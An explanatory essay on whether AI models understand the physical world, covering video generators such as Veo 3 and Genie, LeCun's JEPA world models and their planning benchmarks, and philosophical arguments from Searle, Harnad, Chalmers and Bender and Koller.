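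Counting the best of ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than a user would find it. If a model has probability p of solving a maze on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. When p is 0.14, that chance is 0.78, so a model that fails six times out of seven could match Veo 3's result on the small mazes. Scores also depended on the wording of the prompt, with a gap of as much as 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts in a task of completing symmetrical patterns.

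Another difficulty is that a language model rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it, and the researchers think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task from the picture, so Veo itself seems to have helped solve those.

Veo 3 did worst on visual analogies, in which it was shown how one object changes and had to change another in the same way. It could do this for color and size, but for reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected from guessing. This casts some doubt on the claim that the model represents objects in space. However, it may have failed because it misunderstood the task, since it could generate new views of objects when instructed to do so directly.

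A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that video models do perform worse when instructions are unclear. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, gave two newer systems, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, worked examples along with the instructions. They couldn't know which tasks had occurred in the training data, so they invented some. One task was to scramble colors so that the new red value is 255 minus the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red plus 128, starting again from 0 after 255. This turns the green of grass (80, 160, 40) into a pinkish violet (215, 160, 208).

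Omni did no better when given the rule only in words than if it had left the picture untouched. One worked example reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts for still pictures, and four examples reduced it further in 28. But a finished picture without its original helped almost as much as a complete pair. Such a picture shows what colors the result should have but nothing about the rule, so Omni's first improvement may have come largely from matching the example's appearance. The further gains from more examples are better evidence that it was working out the rule, although Hochlehnert and colleagues caution that such gains alone aren't conclusive.

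Examples also helped both systems with several ordinary visual tasks, such as marking the joints of a moving person. On a test with a ball rolling past obstacles, errors were lowest with two or three examples and rose with more, sometimes because the models blended the example scenes together. Neither system yet matches specialized models. The researchers compare them with language models, which first learned to follow instructions without examples and later to learn from examples in the prompt. Video models seem to be acquiring these abilities in the same order.

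### Scenes that a user can explore

Google's Genie models test prediction differently because what they must predict depends on the user's actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported in *Genie 3* that scenes stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reached back about one minute. For instance, trees beside a building looked the same when they came back into view. Other methods keep scenes consistent by storing a three-dimensional model of them. Genie 3 stores no such model, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter call its consistency an emergent capability.

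This is expected if the argument from prediction is right, but a memory of earlier frames could explain part of it. When the user turns back to an earlier viewpoint, the network can largely copy what it generated before. Walking around the building to see the same trees from behind is a harder test, because the network then needs some equivalent of the trees' positions in space.

Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 October 2026, adds sound, including characters who talk to the user. How long its scenes last is uncertain. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google DeepMind's own page, *Genie 4*, gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, whereas Genie 3 allowed a few minutes. The two figures for Genie 4 may refer to different versions,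 because a one-minute session can't demonstrate two minutes of consistency. The company's figure is the safer one for the system that users can now try.

Google DeepMind warns that details and objects can drift, more so as a session gets longer or the user makes several complicated changes. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collected examples that viewers had spotted in the launch videos. A castle tower changed from square to round, and a motorcyclist gained a helmet although the published prompt specified that he had none. These are casual observations of a few clips, so they don't show how common such errors are.

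Genie 4 also relies on other models. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini Omni anchors the appearance and behavior of the scene, and other Gemini models do the reasoning that helps keep it coherent. Gangwar says Gemini 3.8 Flash guides Genie by breaking a complicated event into steps, observing the frames as Genie generates them, and revising the steps if the user intervenes. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan for a task and passed each step to Genie as a caption. This arrangement makes the scenes a less direct test of what predicting video teaches a network. If a character who sets out to cross a room reaches the door, that may be because a language model included "reach the door" in its plan. Relying on Gemini need not count against the argument, since the Gemini models also learned mainly by prediction, but the knowledge of what should happen next may then come largely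 from text.

### Different models can fit the same recordings

The weakest step in the argument leads from predicting well to having the right model. Suppose that a network learns from videos of cups falling off tables, all 75 centimeters high. It might learn any of three rules for how long a fall takes:

| Rule | Table, 75 cm | Balcony, 3 m | Table on the Moon, 75 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fall takes 0.39 seconds | 0.39 s | 0.39 s | 0.39 s |
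| 0.45 × √height | 0.39 s | 0.78 s | 0.39 s |
| √(2 × height / gravity) | 0.39 s | 0.78 s | 0.96 s |

Heights are in meters, and gravity is 9.8 meters per second squared on Earth and 1.62 on the Moon. All three rules give the same predictions on the training videos and therefore have the same loss, so training does not favor the third rule, although it is the only one that is right everywhere.

Supporters reply that nobody trains a large model on a single kind of table. Videos of balconies, cliffs and staircases eliminate the first rule, and footage of astronauts counts against the second. As the data become more varied, fewer wrong rules fit them. A network also has too few adjustable settings to store a separate answer for every situation, and a general rule needs fewer of them. Some supporters add that networks with different designs and training data represent things more similarly as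 they grow, which would be odd if many different models of the world fitted the data equally well.

The reply is strong for anything that varies often in the recordings but weaker for what varies rarely, because the training loss is an average. If one clip in a million shows a fall on the Moon, and using the wrong rule adds 5 to the loss on that clip, the average rises by only 0.000005. Training a larger network for longer may eventually produce gains this small, but larger ones, such as rendering hair better, will usually come first. Tests of physics in unfamiliar situations are therefore more informative than the overall quality of a model's videos. Sutskever himself said in November 2025 that current models generalize far worse than people do.

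More footage of the same kind cannot distinguish between some models of the world. For example, two lamps that always go on and off together may be wired in series, so that removing one bulb puts out the other, or in parallel, so that the other stays lit. A network that has learned either arrangement will predict equally well every recording in which nobody removes a bulb.

Supporters can answer that the internet has many videos of people taking out bulbs, dropping cups and pulling things apart, and that a network learns the results of these actions by predicting the videos. The videos give it many recorded experiments to learn from, but other people chose those experiments, and rarely to make a fair comparison. For example, sensible people turn off the power before they unscrew a bulb, so a second lamp goes dark whether the two are wired in series or in parallel.

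## The view that a model must predict abstract states and the effects of actions

Anyone who unscrewed one of the two bulbs with the power on would know which circuit connected the lamps. Yann LeCun thinks a model of the world should predict the effects of such interventions. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, led AI research at Meta for years and has since co-founded AMI Labs to build such models. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University, defines a world model by its ability to predict the outcome of an intervention, much as reinforcement learning does. This definition ties understanding closely to control, because a person who can predict what each possible action would do to an engine or a kitchen can choose the one that brings about the result they want.

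### Why LeCun would not predict words or pixels

LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what people learn about the physical world. He said in a May 2025 interview, reported in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. His slides compare the data used to train a language model with the visual data a four-year-old has taken in. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, which comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

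The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a child staring at a wall receives as many bytes as one watching a cup fall, and LeCun himself thinks most visual detail isn't worth predicting. His examples of fast learning are more persuasive. A ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without training, and a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

Video could supply what text omits, but LeCun objects to predicting it pixel by pixel. Suppose a camera films a cup in front of a window, and moving leaves fill 30 percent of the frame and the cup 1 percent. If even the best prediction has an average squared error of 0.04 on the leaf pixels, those pixels add 0.012 to the loss. An average squared error of 0.1 on the cup pixels adds only 0.001. Predicting the cup perfectly would lower the loss by about 8 percent, and the rest would come from leaf movements that nobody can predict.

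In the 2016 experiments that LeCun cites, networks predicted blurry video frames, a problem that diffusion models have since overcome. LeCun nevertheless asserts in his slides that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with noisy, continuous data such as video. That is hard to reconcile with Emu3, a token-based model that generates video. His more modest claim still stands, that a model which must generate every leaf on a tree uses much of its capacity and computation on irrelevant detail.

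A small experiment supports this claim. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared predicting representations with predicting inputs in a simulation of a point moving on a plane. Planning with predicted representations held up better as noise increased and the goal was placed further away, with the widest gap at 25 steps. The simulation is much simpler than a real setting such as a kitchen, but it isolates the difference that LeCun cares about.

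### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the version that includes actions, an encoder E turns the current image x_t into a representation z_t. A predictor P takes this representation and an action a_t, and outputs a guess at the next representation. The encoder also processes the image that actually followed, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the result:

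z_t = E(x_t)

ẑ_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)

L = ‖ ẑ_{t+1} − E(x_{t+1}) ‖²

Suppose, for simplicity, that the encoder outputs a single number, the cup's distance in centimeters from the left end of the table. The cup is at 40, a hand pushes it 10 centimeters to the right, and the predictor outputs 49. The encoder outputs 50 for the next image, so the loss is 1. The leaves outside the window don't affect the loss, because the encoder's output doesn't include them.

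The encoder's freedom to drop information also creates the method's main difficulty. If the encoder outputs 7 for every image, the predictor can reach zero loss by always outputting 7, and the model learns nothing. Researchers call this collapse and prevent it in several ways. One is to calculate the target with a second encoder, whose settings are a slowly changing average of the first one's, and to block training from adjusting the target to make it easier to predict. Another, SIGReg, penalizes a batch of representations unless they spread out like a bell curve in every direction the software samples.

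A JEPA can avoid complete collapse and still discard information that matters. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes encoders that met the prediction objective after discarding both the tool that pushed objects and the objects themselves. A still background is easy to predict, so the encoder can represent it at the expense of the small part of the image that matters. The remedy was an inverse-dynamics loss, which requires the model to infer an action from the representations before and after it. The model can't do this if the encoder has discarded the tool. LeCun presents the ability to ignore irrelevant detail as an advantage of JEPAs, but the basic objective selects for what is predictable, so something else has to make the model keep what is relevant.

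### Planning as a search for actions

To use a trained JEPA, a person typically supplies an image of the goal, such as the cup at 55 centimeters. The encoder turns it into a representation z_g, and the planner looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted end state is nearest to it:

choose a_1, …, a_H to minimize ‖ ẑ_H − z_g ‖

The cross-entropy method is a common search procedure. The software tries random candidates, keeps the best and draws new ones close to them. If the cup is at 40 and the goal is 55, the model predicts that pushes of 5, 10, 20 and 30 centimeters will move the cup to 45, 50, 60 and 70. The pushes of 10 and 20 come closest, so the software draws the next candidates from around 15. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again, which corrects many errors before they build up.

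The world model is separate from the goal and the method of scoring outcomes, so the same model can be used for many tasks. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a larger design with six modules, including a perception module, the world model, a module that scores outcomes and an actor that proposes actions. LeCun contrasts this design with agents based on language models, which he says choose an action directly from the situation, with no way to predict its effects.

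### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

The best-known demonstration, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), comes from LeCun's time at Meta. The model first trained on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Software hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict the representations of the hidden parts. The videos in this first stage had no record of actions.

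For the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. Each action was a list of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The researchers used no rewards and no labels for the operator's goal or success. The encoder's representation is abstract because it leaves information out, even though each encoded frame contained 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers, more than the 196,608 color values in the image.

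Assran and colleagues then ran the model on arms of the same type in two laboratories that were absent from the training data. In one test, the movement that the model rated best had the right direction but only about half the right length. Since the arm planned again after every action, it still ended within 4 centimeters of its goal. The researchers also compared the model with Octo, a system that goes directly from images to actions. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings before the researchers trained it further. Each figure here covers 20 trials:

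| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

A second comparison addresses LeCun's criticism of generating video. The researchers adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to predict the results of the arm's actions. Cosmos needed four minutes to plan a single action, so picking up and placing an object would take more than an hour. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds, even though it tried ten times as many candidate actions in each round. In the laboratory where they tested both, Cosmos never picked up and placed the cup or the box, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80 percent of trials with the cup and 50 percent with the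 box. This is good evidence that predicting representations takes less computation, but weaker evidence that video generators can't plan, because this was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and the researchers were developing the rival method.

People also did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the model three goal images of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the model switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions until they found one that worked. The problem of the two lamps remains, since the operators probably chose their actions to suit the situation.

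### H-JEPA and longer plans

A planner that works in small steps has trouble with distant goals, because its errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly. LeCun illustrates the solution, planning at several levels of detail, with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the highest level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane, rather than a series of muscle movements. Getting to the airport becomes the goal of a more detailed plan, which starts with going down to the street and finding a taxi.

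Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, built a hierarchy of this kind in *H-JEPA* (October 2026). Each level is a JEPA with its own representation, and each of its steps covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level plans toward the final goal. Its first predicted state becomes the goal of the next level down, and so on to the lowest level, which outputs the actions.

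The researchers tested it on four simulated tasks. In AntMaze a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and in FourRoom a dot finds its way through doors while another dot moves about as a distraction. Cube requires an arm to pick up and place a cube, and Push-T requires pushing a T-shaped block into position. The one-level baseline was LeWorldModel, an earlier JEPA from LeCun's circle. For each model, the researchers chose the search settings that had worked best on separate tasks within a limit of 100 trillion calculations per attempt. The success rates are averages over three training runs:

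| Task | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| FourRoom | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

On AntMaze, the three-level model used less computation for planning than the one-level model. The collapse on Push-T probably comes from a shortage of data. A four-level model needs recordings at least 121 steps long, and the average Push-T recording has only 125 steps, so the four-level model trained on 14 percent as many examples as the one-level model.

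The higher levels also lost detail in the way LeCun predicts. Probes could read the walking robot's position at every level, but its leg movements and the distracting dot, which sometimes jumped to a random place, became harder to recover at higher levels. This loss happened only where some things changed at least three times as fast as others. In Push-T, Cube and recordings of real robots, the higher levels discarded little.

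Zhang and colleagues also tested a hierarchy that used several time scales but the same representation at each. H-JEPA did nearly twice as well as this hierarchy on AntMaze and about equally well on FourRoom and Push-T. Much of the improvement on some tasks therefore comes from dividing a long problem into short ones, whether or not the model forms more abstract representations.

For real robots, the study used recordings and measured how closely the planned movements matched those of a human operator, without running the plans on a physical robot. When the model was trained without an inverse-dynamics loss, the score was zero because the encoder retained information about the background but not the robot's arm.

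### Accurate predictions and bad plans

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) attributes poor planning in a copy of LeWorldModel, a JEPA, to the objective rather than the predictor. In the TwoRoom task, which is to move a dot through a door to a goal, the system reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of those 100 steps away. Yet its predictions 75 steps ahead had only 19 percent of the error that would come from assuming that nothing moved, and a simple probe could read the dot's position from the representation almost perfectly.

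The problem was the measure of distance to the goal. As the dot moved away from the goal, the distance between representations rose at first, then leveled off, and fell slightly beyond about 120 units. The planner could therefore score a move in the wrong direction as progress. Without retraining the world model, Singh replaced the measure with a small network that estimated how many steps separate two images. Success on the distant goals rose to 98 percent.

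The protection against collapse may be partly responsible. In *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) calculate that if two representations are independent lists of 192 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the distance between them is about 19.6, give or take 1. Almost all pairs are therefore roughly the same distance apart. Singh measured average distances between 19.7 and 20.7 for dots anywhere from 40 to 300 units apart, which closely fits the calculation but doesn't prove the cause. Singh's repair worked less well on the original developers' version of the model. There, the learned measure raised success from 14 to 34 percent, while a simpler measure based on decoded position reached 70 percent.

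Better prediction during training does not always bring better planning either. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training LeWorldModel and tested its planning as training progressed. On Push-T, the first extra pass through the data cut prediction error by 32 percent and raised the planning success rate from 90 to 94 percent. After that, the error kept falling but had almost no correlation with success (−0.01). On TwoRoom, a 93 percent reduction in error brought no detectable improvement in planning. They also found that the success rate of an unchanged model could vary by up to 26 percentage points with the random seed of the evaluation, so small improvements in this field are suspect.

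LeCun could reply that his design already treats the cost as a separate module, and that these studies found faults in the cost rather than in the world model. This defense is fair, but it weakens the link between understanding and control. Singh's model represented the dot's position and predicted its movement well, but still could not steer it across two rooms.

Other researchers have tried to give the planner better directions. Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, point out that a picture of the goal shows where to end up without showing the route. They trained a second predictor on demonstrations to propose intermediate goals, and it needed no record of the demonstrators' actions. Zhao and colleagues gave their model, Dual-WM, one representation for nearby movements and another for distant goals. They also included an unusual competitor, a controller based on the language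 model Gemini 3.8 Flash. With goals 100 steps away, the success rates were:

| Task | LeWorldModel | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Dual-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27% | 90% | 93% |
| Reacher (a jointed arm) | 76% | 85% | 93% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes on a grid) | 16% | 35% | 52% |
| Push-T | 20% | 2% | 41% |
| Cube | 54% | 30% | 68% |

Gemini did well at navigating between rooms but almost never pushed the block into place. Its success at navigation counts against LeCun's claim that agents based on language models can't plan, though its failures on Push-T and Cube are the kind he would expect. The best JEPA, which had been trained on recordings of each task, won every comparison.

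The tasks remain simple. Push-T, Reacher, Cube and TwoRoom are all simulations with very few objects, much simpler than the dinner table in LeCun's lecture. In November 2026, *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reached an average success rate of 96.5 percent on the four tasks, which suggests that their easier settings leave little room for improvement. Success fell to 74 percent when the researchers changed the conditions during the task.

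### Allies who start from somewhere else

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which developed Emu3, also wants models to predict the next physical state of the world, not just the next token. It disagrees with LeCun about how to represent that state. Its Emu3.5 model still generates pictures, while LeCun advises researchers to abandon generative models. Generating pictures takes computation, but it lets people see what the model got wrong. In the clock test that the academy's head proposed, anyone can see where the hands are in a generated picture, whereas a researcher would need a probe to read the time from a JEPA's representation.

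Benjamin Spiegel's 2025 essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* proposes starting with an embodied agent that perceives and acts in an environment, and letting specialized abilities develop from that. Spiegel argues that a language model can learn the state of a board game from written moves because symbols describe such a game completely, but that they don't completely describe sweeping a floor or untying a knot. He also thinks that researchers who join models of text, images and actions mistake human categories of data for the natural parts of a mind.

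LeCun agrees that action is important but gives it a smaller share of the training. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 16,000 hours of internet video for every hour of robot recordings, and it could still pick up unfamiliar objects in new laboratories. This suggests that a system can learn much of what it needs by watching, then learn the effects of its own actions later. General-purpose language models now control robots too, after first learning from text and images. Both examples make it harder to say which abilities require a body from the start, but they don't refute Spiegel, whose claim is about human-level general intelligence.

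Igor Farkaš, Michal Vavrečka and Stefan Wermter argue in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) that the order of learning matters as well. They say children build complex concepts on simpler ones, whereas developers train models on huge datasets in random order. A child handles cups long before learning the word "fragile", but a single training batch may contain the word, a photograph of a cup and an essay on ceramics. On this view, adding cameras or robot arms won't produce deep understanding unless the system also learns in a sensible order. V-JEPA 2 followed such an order only loosely, learning from video before it learned about actions.

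Researchers can test the argument by training the same network on the same data in different orders. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, teams trained language models on no more words than a child encounters by adolescence, and most attempts to arrange the text from easy to hard helped little. The challenge used only text, so its results provide little evidence about learning through action.

In the H-JEPA study, researchers trained the lower level of a two-level AntMaze model, froze it, and then trained the upper level. When the lower level learned from random exploration and the upper level from purposeful walks, the model reached 67 percent of its goals. When the two kinds of data were swapped, it reached 2 percent. When both levels learned from the full mixture in the same two stages, it reached 40 percent. The experiment changed both the order of the data and which level received each kind,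 so it can't separate the two effects, but it shows that what a system learns first can greatly affect what it can do later.

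## Arguments that added senses are neither enough for understanding nor required for it

LeCun and the developers of video generators disagree about what a model should predict, but both expect it to understand the world better if it learns from images as well as text. Some philosophers doubt that senses matter so much for understanding. John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer with a camera understands no more than a computer without one. David Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could still think.

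### The man in the room and the television camera

Searle was responding to programs like Roger Schank's at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

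In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, he has received a story and questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running these rules as a program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

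Supporters of the robot reply argued that the room lacks contact with the world. They suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk and hammer nails. Searle answered by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's limbs, but he knows neither fact and still only matches shapes.

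The same answer applies to current multimodal models. In Qwen3-VL, each patch of a photograph enters the encoder as a list of numbers. A man doing the network's arithmetic by hand would multiply and add these numbers as instructed, then combine the results with the numbers for the user's words. He could do this without learning that one list came from a picture of a cup and another from the word "cup", and sound from a microphone would also reach him as lists of numbers.

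Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that causal links to the outside world matter as well as symbols. But the man's ignorance of what the symbols refer to is weak evidence against those links, which run from the cup through the camera to the symbols whether or not he is aware of them. A person can likewise understand what a cup is even though no single neuron in their brain does.

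Other critics said that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. It doesn't quite follow that the system wouldn't understand it either. Someone who memorized a chess program could produce winning moves in a code without knowing that she was playing chess, even though her calculations would track every piece. A process can therefore contain information that the person carrying it out lacks. Searle would answer that such information exists only for an outsider who interprets the code, and that by this standard a stomach processes information too.

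Searle considered the brain a machine, so he accepted that machines can think. He thought understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, much as photosynthesis depends on chemistry, and that other materials might have the same powers. He argued that a simulation of every neuron, built from water pipes and valves, would copy only the pattern of the brain's activity. If he is right, a model that handles text, images and sound lacks understanding for the same reason as one that handles text alone.

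### What Harnad thought sensors would add

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also started from the Chinese room, but he gave the senses a much larger role. In 1990, as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts, he asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more definitions, so the learner never gets from the words to the things.

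His solution was to connect some of the symbols to two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. An iconic representation preserves the pattern an object makes on the sense organs, which helps a system tell two cups apart. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish one category from another, such as cups from bowls. The system needs its senses to learn a basic vocabulary, but it can learn much of the rest from descriptions. In Harnad's example, a system that can recognize horses and stripes can recognize the first zebra it encounters if it has learned that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

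Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories. CLIP's image encoder, which learned from captions, comes close to what he had in mind. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that connecting a word to a visual representation only connects two things inside the system. It doesn't explain what makes the visual representation about cups. Resemblance alone can't explain this, because a picture of a cup also resembles a picture of a toy cup or a good drawing of one.

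### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) use three cases from philosophy to argue that a system might have a world model, predict what the objects around it will do and still not understand what is going on. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't claim that AI can't understand.

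The first case is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is a prime number, someone sets up 641 dominoes in an input track and tips over the first. Waves of falling dominoes run through loops that test for divisors. If they find one, a signal runs down the divisor track; otherwise it runs down another. Suppose someone asks why a certain domino on the divisor track never fell. Using a model that tracks dominoes, one can answer that its neighbor never fell, nor did the neighbor's neighbor, but a better explanation is that 641 is prime.

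The tracking model would correctly predict the machine's result for every number. If someone removed the loop that tests for 7, it would also correctly predict that the machine now wrongly classifies 49 as prime. A person who knows about primes has a different advantage, because she can tell that a machine built from marbles to perform the same test would also classify 641 as prime, and she can tell this without tracing the marbles.

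An obvious reply to the domino case is to let the model's states include "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can include any abstraction, no failure could count against the theory that understanding consists of having a world model. An anonymous conference reviewer of their work found this circular, because Gupta and Pruthi define world models narrowly and then object that they are too narrow. The reviewer has a point, since researchers could use probes and interventions to test whether a particular network represents primality, as they do for the positions of chess pieces. LeCun also proposes abstract states. The domino case is therefore a good argument against models that track only visible objects, but a weaker one against world models in general.

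The mathematician Henri Poincaré distinguished understanding a proof from checking its steps. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by supposing a complete list of them, multiplying them together and adding 1. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, the result is 31, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three, so at least one prime is missing from the list. A person can verify every step without seeing why anyone would think of multiplying the primes.

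Gupta and Pruthi think a model that represents a proof as a series of states is like such a checker. But AI systems now find proofs as well as check them. Another reviewer mentioned Google's Gemini Deep Think, which solved five problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Finding a proof requires choosing steps with the conclusion in mind, which is much of what Poincaré wanted. This makes the case less useful as a guide to what actual systems lack, though it doesn't refute Gupta and Pruthi, who allow that AI may come to understand by other means.

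The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump inward. In hydrogen, a jump from the third orbit to the second gives off red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometers. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that a person can picture these jumps without understanding the theory, because understanding it requires knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain wavelengths.

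Popper's standard is demanding, since a student who can calculate every line in hydrogen's spectrum but knows nothing of the history surely understands something about hydrogen. She does not know what problem Bohr was trying to solve, and she could learn that more easily from books than from pictures. The case supports the claim that senses are not enough, but it gives no reason to think that a model also trained on many physics texts would lack this knowledge.

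### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) defends the possibility of pure thinkers, beings that can think but cannot sense anything. In the 11th century, the philosopher Avicenna had already imagined a person created in midair, with no sensations, who would still be aware of existing. A pure thinker might also reason about numbers and logic. If such a being is possible, the lack of senses alone doesn't show that a language model can't think.

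Some philosophers would reject the example because they believe that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's causal links to her surroundings. Even if the example succeeds, it removes only one objection to thinking machines and doesn't show that any existing model thinks. It also works best for mathematics, and doesn't establish that someone without senses could understand everyday objects. A pure thinker could define a cup as an open container for liquid, but it is hard to see how she would acquire the ideas of space and liquid.

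Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the meaning of a concept comes largely from its role among other concepts. "Cup" connects to drinking, handles, breaking and washing up, and a person who grasps enough of these connections knows a good deal of what the word means. Meaning must involve more than reference to actual objects, because "unicorn" has a meaning but refers to nothing, and "morning star" and "evening star" differ in meaning although both refer to Venus. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes in a survey of the debate that people also learn "justice", "prime number" and "quark" without perceiving what the words stand for.

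Piantadosi and Hill offer conceptual role as an alternative to reference, whereas Chalmers holds that a pure thinker's thoughts would have definite conditions under which they were true.

Relations between concepts may not determine which things the concepts are about, which is a difficulty for Piantadosi and Hill. An unlabeled map of a small island might fit several islands equally well. More detail would rule out most of them, and language contains a great deal of detail, but something outside the map has to connect it to one island. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they claim only that a model without reference still captures important aspects of meaning.

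People born blind provide some evidence about what language can teach. The philosopher John Locke thought they might learn that marigolds are yellow but would never understand color. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested a version of this claim in 2021. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to name yellow as the color of a banana. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a color than two cars. The two groups also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colors they do.

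An earlier study by Kim, Bedny and Giulia Elli compared what blind and sighted adults knew about how animals look. The two groups largely agreed on size, shape and texture but not on color, even though color was the easiest of these features for sighted people to describe. Blind participants seemed to work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, instead of remembering descriptions.

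These results are evidence that people can understand how a visible property works without ever having seen it. They don't show that a system could do the same with no senses at all, because blind people have touch, hearing and a lifetime of handling objects. A concept like "surface", which helps to explain color, may depend on those other senses.

### The octopus and its photographs

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that text alone is not enough for understanding. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It can manage small talk, but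 when the islander asks how to build a coconut catapult, or how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus has no idea what coconuts, bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail at such requests, but language models have since become good at them, which counts against the prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore discuss a version in which the islanders never notice the switch. This version predicts no failure and relies only on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing apart from what the islanders read into them.

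Training a model on images affects Bender and Koller's argument more than improving its answers does. Their claim was about systems that learn from linguistic form alone, and they allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training data also contained something beyond form. Suppose the octopus in their thought experiment, which learns language by intercepting messages on an undersea cable, also intercepted photographs sent with them. It could learn that "coconut" goes with brown, hairy, round things and "bear" with large furry ones, and the argument as they stated it would no longer apply.

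On Bender and Koller's account, photographs would not be enough for the octopus to understand the messages, because meaning is a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus couldn't tell from a photograph of a bear whether the islander is asking for help, boasting or joking. Bender and Koller can accept that images supply some of what was missing, while holding that the octopus must still work out why people say what they say. Searle could not accept this, because the photographs would just be more symbols to the man in the room.

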